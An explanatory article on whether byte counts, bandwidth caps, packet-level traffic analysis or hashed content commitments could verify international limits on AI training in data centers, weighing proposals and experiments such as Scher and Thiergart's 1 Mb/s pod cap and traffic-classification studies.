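# Are byte counts enough to verify limits on AI training, or is detailed traffic analysis needed?

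## What network measurements can show about an AI data center

An AI data center houses specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), connected by a network. Its owner can use the same chips to train a new model or to run a finished one for customers, and the two activities look alike from outside the building. States that agreed to limit training would need a way to tell the two apart, ideally without revealing the owner's code, data and models to a rival. Network measurement is one candidate, because chips that train a model together have to exchange a great deal of data over cables, where someone other than the owner can count it.

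In writing on this subject, the "prover" runs the data center and must show compliance, and the "verifier" checks it. Writers disagree about what the verifier should record. Some would accept a byte count, meaning the total data that crossed a link in a stated period. Others want the size and timing of every packet, or evidence of what the packets contained.

So far the field has produced proposals and small prototypes. In 2025 Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify rules on data-center computation but could after about five years of serious effort. As of late November 2026, no agreement in force appears to require such measurement. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the understanding that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached that month covers human control of military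 decisions and does not appear in any written statement. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI exempts national security, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*.

### What training sends and inference does not

A language model is a very long list of numbers called weights, which training adjusts in repeated steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the real continuation, and work backwards through the model's layers to calculate how each weight should change to reduce the error. Engineers call these corrections gradients. The software applies them in a weight update, and the next step starts from the updated model. Training compute is the total arithmetic in all the steps, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

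A large training run needs thousands of chips, and there are several ways to divide the work among them. With data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The copies then synchronize by combining their updates, since otherwise they would diverge. This synchronization involves sending roughly one number per weight, however much text the copies have just processed.

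With pipeline parallelism, each group holds only some of the layers. It passes its intermediate results to the group that holds the next layers and later receives gradients back, so the traffic does grow with the amount of text. Production runs combine both methods and also split single layers among chips, which takes so much communication that operators keep it on the fastest and shortest links.

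Inference means running a finished model to answer requests, without changing its weights. If the model is too large for one chip, the chips running it must communicate constantly. But separate copies of the model, serving different customers, don't need to communicate with each other.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate how much network traffic training and serving would each produce for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per number, its gradients fill about 1.34 terabytes. A node (here, a tightly linked group of chips) that sends and receives that much in each ten-second training step moves roughly 260 GB per second. A node of 72 GPUs serving the same model to customers might produce 10,000 tokens, or word fragments, per second on each GPU, which at two bytes a token comes to 1.4 MB per second. They call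 these figures imprecise, and the ten-second step is only what they consider a reasonable order of magnitude. Still, if either figure were off by a factor of ten, training would produce more than ten thousand times as much traffic as serving.

### Where the verifier measures

That gap exists between copies of a model, so whether a verifier can see it depends on which links are watched. Chips are grouped into servers, servers into racks, and racks into pods. A pod is a group of chips with fast links among themselves and a measured or capped link to everything else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses a pod of 128 chips. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by nacicankaya last updated in April 2026, uses a commercial unit of 32 servers and 256 GPUs, and adds that Google's pods can exceed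 9,000 chips. An entire frontier training run could finish inside a pod that large without synchronizing with another pod, in which case a meter on the links between pods would record almost no traffic.

Network engineers call traffic within a data center east-west and traffic between the data center and the outside world north-south. East-west traffic includes synchronizations and the loading of training data and model weights from storage. North-south traffic consists mainly of customers' requests, the model's answers and the operators' commands. A training run confined to one building produces little north-south traffic, but a run spread over several buildings has to synchronize over the north-south links. Scher and Thiergart think a state that wanted to cheat might well spread a run this way, combining sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each.

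The outbound traffic of a data center that only serves a model depends on how many bytes it sends per token. The estimate by nacicankaya for the 256-GPU unit is 0.77 gigabits per second, or 96 MB per second, based on 385,000 output tokens per second at 250 bytes each. A token is a few letters long, and nearly all of the 250 bytes is formatting that the web interface adds. At the two bytes per token that Sarbakysh and Moskvin count, the same service would send less than 1 MB per second. Anyone who writes a limit in bytes must first decide whether that formatting counts.

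### Six levels of detail

A verifier can keep a sparse or a detailed record of the traffic on a link. Suppose two pods use low-communication training, in which groups of chips work alone for many steps between synchronizations. The best-known method is DiLoCo. Each pod trains its own copy of a model with 8 billion weights for about an hour, and then the pods exchange their accumulated changes. At two bytes per weight, that is 16 GB, and the transfer takes 100 seconds. The table shows what each kind of record would contain for that hour if nothing else used the link.

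| Level of detail | What the verifier records | How the exchange appears |
|---|---|---|
| Total bytes | One number for the period | 16 GB |
| Average rate over minutes | One number per interval | 4.4 MB/s as an hourly average; in five-minute averages, at most 53 MB/s |
| A reading every second | 3,600 numbers an hour | 100 readings of 160 MB/s, the rest near zero |
| Connection records | Both addresses, start, end and bytes each way | One long transfer between two particular machines (or several parallel ones) |
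| Size and time of each packet | One entry per packet | About 4 million packets of 4 KB, one every 25 microseconds |
| Content | The data, or a fingerprint of it | The 8 billion numbers |

A 16 GB exchange stands out on some links but not on others. Two pods that only serve customers have little reason to send each other data, so the byte count alone already looks odd between them. It doesn't look odd on the link that leaves the building, because a busy 256-GPU unit sends its customers an estimated 96 MB of answers per second, or 16 GB in under three minutes. The exchange would add less than 5% to that link's total for the hour.

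One-second readings would make it visible again, as a jump from 96 to 256 MB/s that lasts 100 seconds and recurs every hour. Training traffic tends to be this regular. *HyGra* (2026), which describes a simulator for training networks, reports that the network's state follows a periodic pattern because the chips work through fixed communication schedules. But the prover controls the schedule. If the pods spread the same 16 GB evenly over the hour, they would add a steady 4.4 MB/s instead of a burst, and the total would not change.

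Averaging does something similar unintentionally. Sarbakysh and Moskvin read their counters every 15 seconds and plotted five-minute averages. Ordinary training appeared as a flat line at about 2 GB/s, although they say the actual traffic came in spikes close to the link's full speed. They also point out that a prover could avoid setting off a rate alarm by transferring data between readings. A second alarm on the cumulative total, set at 2 GB per hour, would still go off, so the coarser measurement is sometimes harder to evade.

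Even one second is a long time in a training cluster. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) reports training steps of 0.67 seconds in one test of NVIDIA's network equipment and 2.95 seconds in another. Readings taken once a second cannot distinguish the individual steps in the faster run and would show those in the slower run only roughly. When NVIDIA's engineers look for faults, they take readings every 100 microseconds to 10 milliseconds. On a still finer scale, they find that a healthy link is almost always either sending at full speed or idle during the exchanges that training depends on. They collect these data to repair networks rather than to verify a treaty, but some switches already in data centers can therefore supply far more than a byte count.

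Connection records add the endpoints and the direction of traffic, which helps avoid a common false alarm. Loading a model onto a pod produces a burst as large as a synchronization, but the data flows one way, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin observe, whereas model copies in training both send and receive. Customer traffic differs from both because it goes to a great many addresses.

Packet-level traffic analysis infers what a machine is doing from the size, timing and direction of its packets, without reading their content. It can work on encrypted traffic because ordinary encryption hides a packet's content but not its timing or approximate length. For example, streaming an answer one token at a time produces a long series of small messages, while a synchronization produces a dense run of packets near the maximum size. A prover can pad, delay or merge packets to blur these differences, and how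 far that defeats the analysis has to be tested by experiment.

A verifier can check the content of traffic without holding the data. The prover can keep the data while a device on the link stores only a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the data changes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a schematic design for a gateway that would hash and timestamp everything entering or leaving a data center. The prover would later have to show that its declared work matches the hashes.

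### Three questions a verifier may ask

How much of this detail a verifier needs depends on what the agreement forbids. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into checking that declared uses of computing power are what the prover claims, and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Scher and Thiergart address a narrower problem, whether chips at a known location are taking part in a training run above an agreed size. For network measurement, it helps to separate three questions, because the answer to whether byte counts are enough is different for each.

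Whether large training is happening at a site is a yes-or-no question, so the verifier needs only a difference in traffic big enough to survive some noise and some cheating. For conventional training, the estimates above put that difference at a factor of about 100,000. Byte counts are most likely to be enough for this question, provided the run has to cross the measured links. They would miss a run that fits inside one pod. Low-communication training is harder to classify because it sends much less data across the links, so the result depends on the threshold the verifier sets and on what other traffic the links carry.

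*How much training compute could it have used?* The verifier can't calculate FLOP from a byte count alone. The two pods in the example would exchange the same 16 GB whether they had trained for ten steps or ten thousand since the last synchronization, and whether each had eight chips or eight hundred. To estimate FLOP from bytes, the verifier has to make an assumption about how long copies of the model can train separately before the training suffers. The verifier can set a cruder upper limit without network data by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and the hours they were available. Network measurements are useful to the extent that they bring the estimate below that limit.

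*Are the declared workloads the real ones?* Suppose a prover declares that a pod serves one model, but it actually serves another of similar size that nobody has tested. The two models' traffic could have the same volume and nearly the same timing. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, who favor network limits, concede that the method cannot distinguish inference on one model from inference on another. Packet timing might narrow the possibilities. Firm evidence probably requires the content of the traffic, or hashes of it, and a way to rerun a sample of the declared work and check whether it produces the same data.

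The questions are linked. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the prover keeps a register of what its chips did and then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. This argument supports an upper bound on training compute only if the register is true, so a verifier who uses it to estimate FLOPs also has to check the declared workloads.

The wording of a rule determines what a verifier has to find out. To check a promise that certain pods will only do inference, the verifier has to determine whether training is happening there. To check a limit on the FLOP in any one run, the verifier has to estimate compute. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that developers must test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before deploying them widely. To enforce that rule, a verifier has to know which model is running, and byte counts can't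 establish that.

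## The case for byte counts and bandwidth caps

Supporters of byte counts and bandwidth caps mainly want to know whether a site is taking part in a large training run. They think training produces so much more traffic than inference that a verifier can enforce a ban on training while learning almost nothing else about what the chips are doing.

### The Fixed Set and its successors

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, proposed the "Fixed Set" in 2024. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the maker assembles chips into a pod and authorizes each chip to connect only to the others in that pod. Links outside the pod are very slow. A secure hardware component checks that nobody has changed the arrangement, and the chips stop working if they detect altered firmware or an extra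 chip. The owner can run a model on the pod and sell access to it, but can't easily join hundreds of pods to train a new model.

This design is rigid. Chips in large clusters fail often enough that the owner must be able to swap them, and O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open problem. They also describe a looser version, the adjustable cap, in which each chip has a cryptographic identity, checks the identities of the chips it exchanges data with, and connects to no more than a set number of them. A regulator could raise or lower that number, but an attacker could try to forge the instruction to raise it.

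Researchers from OpenAI, Cambridge, Harvard and Toronto have also suggested restricting bandwidth to clusters of chips, but left the right limit to further research, according to Dark Reading's *What Using Security to Regulate AI Chips Could Look Like* (2024). *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a US policy proposal, lists fixed sets and restricted bandwidth among the features that could help chips meet its security standard for exports.

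Scher and Thiergart kept the small, isolated pod but moved the restriction from the chips to the network equipment, so data centers could apply it to chips they already own. But the verifier would need physical access to the building. A Fixed Set might make that access unnecessary if its chips could reliably report their own condition.

### Counting and capping

With a byte count, the verifier learns afterwards how much data crossed a link, whereas a bandwidth cap restricts the link while the work is running. In the earlier example, two pods exchange 16 GB after each hour of training. A count would show the exchange only once it was over, and the verifier would still have to work out what the data was and persuade someone to act on it. A cap of 1 megabit per second (Mb/s), which is 125 KB per second, would stretch each exchange from 100 seconds to about 36 hours. The pods would then wait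 a day and a half after each hour of training, so the owner would have little reason to start the run.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose both an alarm at 2 GB per hour and a hard limit of 1 MB per second. The alarm is stricter, since the hard limit would allow 3.6 GB in an hour. But the hard limit doesn't depend on how often anyone reads the meter, because a prover can't send a burst through a link that is physically too slow.

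Unlike a bandwidth cap, counting bytes doesn't slow any link, and it lets a verifier overlook a burst that has an innocent explanation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin outline a protocol that uses both. The verifier proposes a default limit of 1 to 10 Mb/s between nodes, and the prover can ask for a higher one if it shows that its inference needs it. The prover then installs the verifier's monitoring program and attests that the program covers every link and that nobody has altered the readings. The verifier checks the reported traffic between every pair of nodes.

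### Why the gap is so large

Synchronization traffic grows with the number of weights, while a token takes up about two bytes however large the model is. The gap therefore depends largely on model size, which has tended to help the verifier because the most capable models are large.

Suppose an operator had to train and serve DeepSeek-R1 over links capped at 1 MB per second. By Sarbakysh and Moskvin's figures, a 72-GPU serving node needs 1.4 MB per second, so it would run at about 70% of full speed. A training node would need more than two weeks just to send the 1.34 TB of gradients from one step, and a large run takes many thousands of steps.

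However, the estimate for inference is higher than the limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend, and eleven times the 125 KB per second that Scher and Thiergart suggest. The estimate assumes 10,000 tokens per second on each GPU, which is the upper end of what Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider realistic. Slower services would fit under these limits, but faster ones would have to compress their text. Scher and Thiergart expect that tokens could be compressed to less than one bit each. At one bit per token, the DeepSeek node would need only 90 KB per second.

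### How Scher and Thiergart arrive at 1 Mb/s

Scher and Thiergart wanted a bandwidth cap that would make training about 100 times slower without affecting text inference. They based their estimates on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B because Meta had published details of how it trained and ran the model. Where they were unsure, they tried to choose figures that made the gap between training and inference look smaller, and they call the result illustrative.

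| Quantity | How they calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pod size | Total GPUs divided by copies of the model, for most of Llama's training | 128 GPUs |
| Gradients per step | 405 billion weights at 2 bytes each | About 810 GB each way |
| Ordinary training | 810 GB every 6.2 seconds | 131 GB/s each way |
| Low-communication training | A hundredth of the data, a hundredth as often | 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s |
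| Inference | 5,000 tokens/s on 16 GPUs, scaled up to 128, at 17 bits per token | 85 KB/s |
| Proposed cap | 13.1 MB/s divided by roughly 100 | 125 KB/s, or 1 Mb/s, each way |

The inference figure is for a pod that does almost nothing except read prompts. Models read text faster than they write it, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that a pod writing answers would send only 17 KB per second. They use 17 bits per token because that is enough to number all 128,000 entries in Llama's vocabulary. As a check, they also calculated how fast text enters a pod during training and got 45 KB per second, which is of the same order.

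Ordinary training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as that inference. If it were the only threat, the verifier could set the cap almost anywhere between the two. The proposed cap is so low because Scher and Thiergart assume that a cheater would use low-communication training and do it well. In their scenario, the pods synchronize once every 100 steps and compress each exchange to a hundredth of its size. They base the infrequent synchronization on experiments with models of up to 1.1 billion weights, and the compression on a method that shrank gradients 117-fold during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Nobody had shown the two working together on a model the size of Llama, and Scher and Thiergart describe multiplying the two reductions as a rough estimate.

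After this ten-thousandfold reduction, training needs only about 150 times as much bandwidth as inference, and the cap has to fall between the two rates. At 125 KB per second, an exchange that a cheater wants to finish in ten minutes takes 18 hours. But the cap is only 1.5 times what the inference pod needs, so a service that ran twice as fast would hit it. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that their extrapolation from 16 GPUs to 128 is a major source of error.

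Judging by the DeepSeek-R1 figures, the error could matter a good deal. If that model's gradient traffic is also cut ten-thousandfold, training needs about 13 MB per second in each direction, almost exactly the same as for Llama. But inference needs 1.4 MB per second, so the ratio of training to inference traffic falls from 150 to about nine. A cap loose enough for that service wouldn't slow the cheater a hundredfold unless the operator compressed the tokens first.

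Scher and Thiergart also considered a cheater who divides the model by layers, so that pods pass on intermediate results instead of full sets of gradients. They imagine a developer who claims to be serving customers on 128 pods of 128 GPUs but is training one very deep model across all of them. If each token's intermediate result consists of 5,000 numbers at two bytes each, a 1 Mb/s link carries 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing the results a hundredfold would raise that to 1,250, which is still about 2,000 times slower than the 2.6 million or so tokens per second at which Meta trained Llama. Scher and Thiergart warn that new model designs might produce intermediate results that compress much further.

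### Loading the model in the first place

A cap this low creates an obvious difficulty for honest operators. Before a pod can serve a model, someone has to copy the weights onto it, and at 1 Mb/s Scher and Thiergart calculate that loading Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days. (The gradients from one ordinary training step are about as large as the weights, so sending them would take 75 days too.)

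One proposal is network equipment with a physical switch that sets the pod's link to either 1 Mb/s or a normal data-center speed, for example 400 Gb/s. The operator could use the fast setting occasionally, such as once every 48 hours, while cameras and visiting inspectors confirm the switch's position. At full speed, loading Llama would take about 16 seconds.

A cheater could use the same opening to synchronize the pods' copies of the model. At Llama's pace, though, each pod would complete nearly 28,000 steps between openings, while the experiments Scher and Thiergart draw on used 100 to 500 steps between synchronizations. The copies would probably drift too far apart for the combined model to be much good, but that is an extrapolation. Scher and Thiergart leave the details of the switch to later work.

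Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest other remedies. The verifier could judge total traffic over a longer period or make exceptions for rare bursts. Or the operator could place the weights on a server the verifier trusts, which would check them and pass them to the pod. Since loading only moves data into the pod, a safer switch could open the inbound link and keep the outbound link slow. The pod could then receive a model but not send out its own updates.

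### Cheap, unintrusive and easy to explain

The case rests on ease of implementation as well as the technical gap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that an engineering team could install software monitors and limiters in a couple of person-weeks, without buying new hardware or modifying the code that runs the models. They also report that another group, Amodo, has used programmable network processors to prototype limits on individual trays of chips. Scher and Thiergart rate their switchable equipment as highly feasible within two years and expect that engineers could adapt existing products.

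The verifier doesn't need to see the owner's algorithms, weights or data, and all the traffic can stay encrypted. This may be what appeals most to two governments that suspect each other of espionage. Sarbakysh and Moskvin concede that traffic volumes could still reveal something about the models running on the chips, although they think operators could easily reduce that risk.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also value how easy the method is to explain. A legislator can understand that copies of a model in training have to exchange enormous files and that copies serving customers don't. A simple device gives engineers fewer chances to make a serious mistake. A company could also adopt the limits voluntarily and report its own numbers before any law required it, with outside checks added later.

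These advantages don't all belong to the same version of the idea. The version that takes a couple of weeks is a program on the prover's own machines, so the prover could make it report anything. Scher and Thiergart's version is meant for rival states, so it adds random inspections, cameras and checks on the suppliers of network equipment. They would also consider putting a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, around each pod, because they worry that a hidden transmitter with the speed of a 5G phone, about 500 Mb/s, could be enough to bring the pod into a training run. A treaty would need something closer to this second version, and the price of the first is a poor guide to what the second would cost.

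Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that if governments later agreed some large training runs were safe, they could permit them by changing the network equipment, but a government that decided to abandon the treaty could make the same change just as quickly.

### Limits on outgoing bytes

AI companies already have their own reason to restrict network traffic, because someone might steal their models. Ryan Greenblatt made this argument in 2024 in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Most stolen files, such as emails or source code, are small enough to hide in ordinary traffic, but a frontier model's weights fill hundreds of gigabytes or more. If a company limits the total data that can leave its inference servers, a thief who controls all of them might still be unable to get the weights out.

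The idea works only if customers' answers take up little space compared with the weights. Greenblatt estimates that, over its time in service, a company's best model will produce at most a few orders of magnitude more data than it contains. He would narrow this gap by compressing the answers. A weaker model, whose theft would matter less, would run both inside and outside the protected network. The outer copy can predict much of each answer, so the inner machines need to send only what it would get wrong. He considers a tenth of a bit per token possible but optimistic. The same technique might get a busy service under a 1 Mb/s cap, but it would require running a second model at both ends of the link.

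Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could fairly cheaply force a thief to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that compressing and restricting uploads would at least be a useful line of defense. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has since included limits on outgoing bandwidth in its ASL-3 security measures, a tier of protection for more capable models.

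This precedent shows that a large developer can limit outgoing bytes and still serve customers. It is weaker evidence that such limits would work in a treaty, because a company that fears theft wants its meter to be accurate, while a state that is secretly training wants it to be wrong.

Preventing weight theft and verifying training limits also depend on different numbers. A thief needs to get the weights out only once, so a company has to worry about the total that leaves over months or years. A verifier cares more about the rate, because pods that train together have to exchange updates repeatedly. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a limit under which a full transfer takes ten hours. That might be slow enough to discourage training across pods but would be useless against theft. They would also place the limit around each pod, whereas upload limits usually apply to a whole data center.

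Compression also helps the thief more than it helps a cheater under a bandwidth cap. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work suggesting that a thief could compress weights to about one bit each and then retrain the model to repair the damage. That kind of repair would use up the time the cheater was supposed to save by training on many pods.

### Could a violator simply train for longer?

A patient violator could still train under a cap by letting the run continue over the slow link until it had used the same training compute. Sarbakysh and Moskvin reply that reasonable limits would slow training prohibitively, for example by a factor of 100. A run that would normally take three months would then take 25 years on the same chips. By that time the model would be obsolete, and the verifier would have had decades to detect the run.

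The reply is convincing if the slowdown really is a factor of 100, but the factor depends on the cap. Scher and Thiergart get roughly this factor from a cap of 125 KB per second and a cheater who needs 13.1 MB per second. The 1 MB per second cap that Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend would slow the same cheater by a factor of only 13, and the three-month run would take a little over three years. A government that cared enough about the result might wait that long. Better compression would have the same effect as a looser cap, since halving the data that pods must exchange halves the slowdown.

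A bandwidth cap protects against a patient violator only if each pod is a small part of what the forbidden run would need. The owner of 128 identical pods could give up on synchronizing them and train on one, which would take about 128 times as long as using all of them at full efficiency. Tightening the cap would not slow this run further, because it would not use the link. If the pods were ten times larger and the site had 13 of them, training on a single pod would take only 13 times as long.

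### What the supporters concede

Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that the method distinguishes training from inference but does little else. They tested it on four GPUs in two nodes and don't claim that their results settle how production systems would behave. Besides runs that fit inside a pod, a cap may miss forms of training that consist mostly of inference or that change only a small fraction of the weights. Some legitimate work, such as weather simulation on AI chips, is neither training nor inference, and they didn't test it.

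Scher and Thiergart add that an agreement would have to revise its limits as methods change. They think low-communication training is unlikely to improve so much that it needs as little traffic as inference. They are more concerned that developers might someday spend most of their computing power generating text for models to learn from. Because generating text is inference, a bandwidth cap would slow only the weight updates that follow. They also expect some pods would have to stop producing images and video, or accept closer oversight in return for a faster link.

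Sarbakysh and Moskvin see one use for interconnect limits beyond blocking training. Llama 3.1 405B doesn't fit at its normal precision on a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, so a data center made up of isolated four-chip pods could show that it has no efficient way to serve a model that large. This would restrict the size of the models at a site, but the verifier still wouldn't know which smaller model was running there. They suggest pairing the limits with reports from the chips themselves or other measurements.

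## The case for closer measurement

People who want more than a byte count disagree about what it lacks. Some think the total is too crude because it leaves out the timing, size and direction of the exchanges, which make training recognizable. Others doubt that any description of traffic patterns would be good enough evidence if a government were determined to cheat. They want the prover to commit to the content of the traffic so that the verifier can check samples later.

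The argument from traffic patterns comes mainly from computer security research on what an eavesdropper can learn from encrypted connections. No published treaty proposal appears to rest on packet timing alone. Detailed proposals support the argument from content, but they are still only designs.

### How training and inference differ on the wire

In data-parallel training, copies of the model usually synchronize through an all-reduce, an operation that gives every copy the sum of all the updates. Suppose four pods each hold a copy of the 8-billion-weight model from the earlier example, and each has 16 GB of updates to share. In the common "ring" version, each pod divides its updates into four blocks of 4 GB. In each round, it sends one block to the next pod in the ring, receives a different block from the previous pod, and adds the numbers it received to its own. After three rounds, each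 pod holds one block that contains the total from all four. The pods then pass these finished blocks around the ring in three more rounds. By the end, each pod has sent 24 GB and received 24 GB. With N pods and S bytes of updates, each pod sends 2(N − 1)/N × S bytes, which is always less than twice S.

An all-reduce is easy to recognize if nobody disguises it. Equal amounts of data flow in both directions at the same time. Each pod has the same neighbors in every exchange, and the exchanges are all the same size because the number of weights doesn't change. The pods also start almost together, since none of them can finish without the others.

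Pipeline traffic grows with the amount of text processed. At the 10 KB per token that Scher and Thiergart assume, a pod that has processed 8,000 tokens sends 80 MB to the pod with the next layers and later receives 80 MB of gradients back. The pods repeat this for several small batches, and then traffic drops while they update their weights. When a model divided in this way serves customers, the forward transfers look much the same, but inference produces no gradients, so nothing of similar size comes back. A verifier could see this difference in a record of traffic in each direction, but not in a single total for the link.

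Customer traffic is much less regular. Requests arrive at times the operator doesn't control, and the answers vary in length. On a busy link, thousands of these requests and answers overlap, and the total traffic rises and falls with demand.

Inference can also involve large transfers inside the data center. Some operators use one group of chips to process prompts and another to generate the answers, and the first group must send the second its working memory of each prompt, known as the key-value cache. nacicankaya lists these transfers among the traffic that a network tap between chips might record. They could resemble modest training traffic on a byte counter, but they go one way and their size varies with the prompt.

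### What step time and partners reveal

The byte total for a training run is the size of each exchange multiplied by the number of exchanges, and a verifier who knows only the total can't separate the two. For example, each pod training Llama 3.1 405B sent about 810 GB every 6.2 seconds by Scher and Thiergart's estimate, or 11.3 petabytes a day. A model with 4 billion weights would produce the same total if its pods synchronized a hundred times as often. With a record of timing, the verifier could see the interval between exchanges and the size of each one, and could divide by two bytes to get a rough number of weights. (If the prover compressed the updates, this number would be too low.)

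Knowing which machines exchange data helps the verifier determine how a job is laid out. Sixty-four pods training one model in a single ring send only about twice as much data per synchronization as the same pods training 32 separate models in pairs. If the pairs synchronized twice as often, the byte totals would roughly match, yet the difference would matter greatly under a treaty that limits the size of any one run. Connection records would distinguish the single ring from the 32 isolated pairs.

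To calculate training compute, the verifier needs to know how much text the pods have processed since the last all-reduce. It can work this out from uncompressed pipeline traffic, because each token adds a fixed number of bytes, but not from the all-reduce itself.

A prover can remove some of these signs more easily than others. Spreading each exchange over an hour hides the burst, as in the earlier DiLoCo example, but two pods that supposedly serve separate customers would still send each other equal amounts of data all day. To hide that, the prover would have to pass the updates through a machine with a good reason to communicate with both pods, such as a storage server, and disguise them as ordinary files. Closer measurement makes cheating more complicated, but it's hard to say by how much until someone tests it against a prover who is trying to hide.

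### What researchers have recovered from traffic

*NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a spy could learn from NVLink, the fast connection between Nvidia's GPUs within a server. The researchers ran 18 programs, eight that simulated molecules and ten that trained neural networks. A spy program on another GPU repeatedly read how many bytes each link had received and timed small transfers of its own, which took longer when the link was busy. The researchers recorded each program 50 times, trained classifiers on 80% of the recordings, and tested them on the rest.

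The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and is 100% for a perfect classifier. With two GPUs in Google's cloud, the best result was 97.8%. With eight GPUs, the best results were 91% on their own machine and 85% in the cloud. Random guessing among 18 programs would be right about 6% of the time.

Most of this spy's information beyond its own timing tests came from a byte counter, the kind of instrument that supporters of byte counts favor, but it read the counter often and separately for each link. It did not record any packets. In a related test, the spy had to identify which of 50 animated characters a graphics program was drawing. It scored about 92% at full speed, but somewhat over 40% when Zhang and colleagues limited it to one reading a second, compared with 2% for guessing. A verifier might therefore gain a good deal by reading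 byte counters more often, without recording individual packets.

The results are limited evidence about what would work under a treaty. All ten neural networks were being trained, so the experiment didn't test whether the spy could distinguish training from inference. The networks were also small, and the chips were several generations old. The classifiers had been trained on other runs of every program, and no program was written to disguise its activity.

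*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment on inference. The researchers sent 60 prompts to each of ten language models, 100 times each, and recorded only the size, direction and arrival time of the encrypted packets. Their classifier identified the model from one conversation with 97.7% accuracy.

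They also repeated the test on a smaller set of conversations to find out which measurements mattered. A "burst" here is an unbroken run of packets in one direction, described by its size, its duration and the gap before the next burst.

| Measurements | Accuracy with only these | Accuracy with everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts | 94.2% | 86.3% |
| Packet sizes | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Packet timing | 66.5% | 95.7% |
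| Order of packets | 48.0% | 95.8% |
| Average rates | 47.8% | 97.3% |
| Total volume and direction | 30.2% | 96.3% |

With all the measurements together, the classifier was 95.7% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. It was much less accurate with total volume and direction than with bursts, and it lost no accuracy when the researchers removed volume and direction from the full set. This is good evidence that totals discard useful information, at least for telling one model from another.

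However, the classifier may have partly been recognizing the software around the model. The smallest burst in a response was almost constant for each model and took eight different values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues think this could reflect differences in how the server divides up an answer, ends it, or attaches extra information. A prover who controls the server could change all of these. The interval between packets, typically 19 to 52 milliseconds depending on the model, is probably harder to fake because it depends partly on how fast the model runs. A prover can delay a fast model's answers but can't easily speed up a slow model. A classifier given only the intervals identified the model 59% of the time.

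The researchers tried two light disguises. Adding instructions before and after each prompt reduced accuracy from 93% to 70%, and changing how randomly the model chose its words reduced it to between 75% and 89%. They discussed padding, delaying and batching packets but didn't test them. In another experiment, they trained a classifier to recognize which of ten tasks a team of AI agents was working on. Its accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the agents communicated in a different pattern from the one in the training data. The agents weren't trying to hide their task, so a prover who deliberately reorganized the work might reduce accuracy further.

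The classifier also had to choose among models whose traffic it had already seen. A verifier would have no such recordings of a secret model. The researchers also assumed that the observer could separate one conversation from another, which may be difficult on a link that carries thousands at once.

Traffic patterns are most useful for detecting training when the byte total is ambiguous. They also supply some of the numbers needed to estimate training compute, including the number of steps and participating pods. They are much weaker evidence that a declared workload is the real one, because a prover could run an undeclared workload with the expected pattern. They can still expose a contradiction, such as a supposed inference pod that sends and receives equal blocks of data every six seconds.

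### Why some researchers want the content

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya argues that a verifier who checked only total training compute or the share of chips used for training would not catch covert AI development. Cankaya has in mind a demanding treaty that would require developers to report models during and after training, run only approved models, and prevent certain uses, such as help with chemical or biological weapons for people without approval.

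Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect. The packets might have the same sizes, intervals and destinations as those of a permitted conversation, so recording them more precisely would not help. Pouryousef and colleagues used the packets of a model's response to guess which of six types of request a user had made, and were right about 67% of the time. But one of those types was "technical explanation", which could cover both a permitted chemistry question and a forbidden one.

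This argument is partly about what a treaty should forbid. If the treaty banned only large training runs, the verifier wouldn't need evidence about individual conversations. Cankaya asks readers whether trying to identify every workload is too ambitious.

### Committing to the data and checking it later

In Cankaya's earlier research note on taps, published as nacicankaya, a tap records packet headers and hashes of the contents. The later draft simplifies this so that only hashes leave the tap.

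Suppose a pod of a few hundred chips has only one link to the outside, and a customer sends it a request. The tap copies the traffic and computes a hash for each group of packets, without identifying where one request ends and the next begins. The prover and the verifier both receive the hashes. The prover recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap has sent the verifier nothing else. It then stores the data and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which request, file or command.

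Weeks or months later, the verifier can choose hashes at random and ask for the data behind them. The prover feeds the data into isolated computers inside its own building. These computers check that the data matches the hashes, reassemble the request and answer, and run the declared model on the request to see whether it gives the same answer. The verifier learns the result but doesn't see the conversation.

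The method works because the prover must commit to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will choose. If the prover secretly used a different model, rerunning the declared one should give a different answer. If it edits the stored answer to match the rerun, the data will no longer fit the hash. This tests whether the declared workloads are the real ones, which neither byte counts nor traffic patterns can settle.

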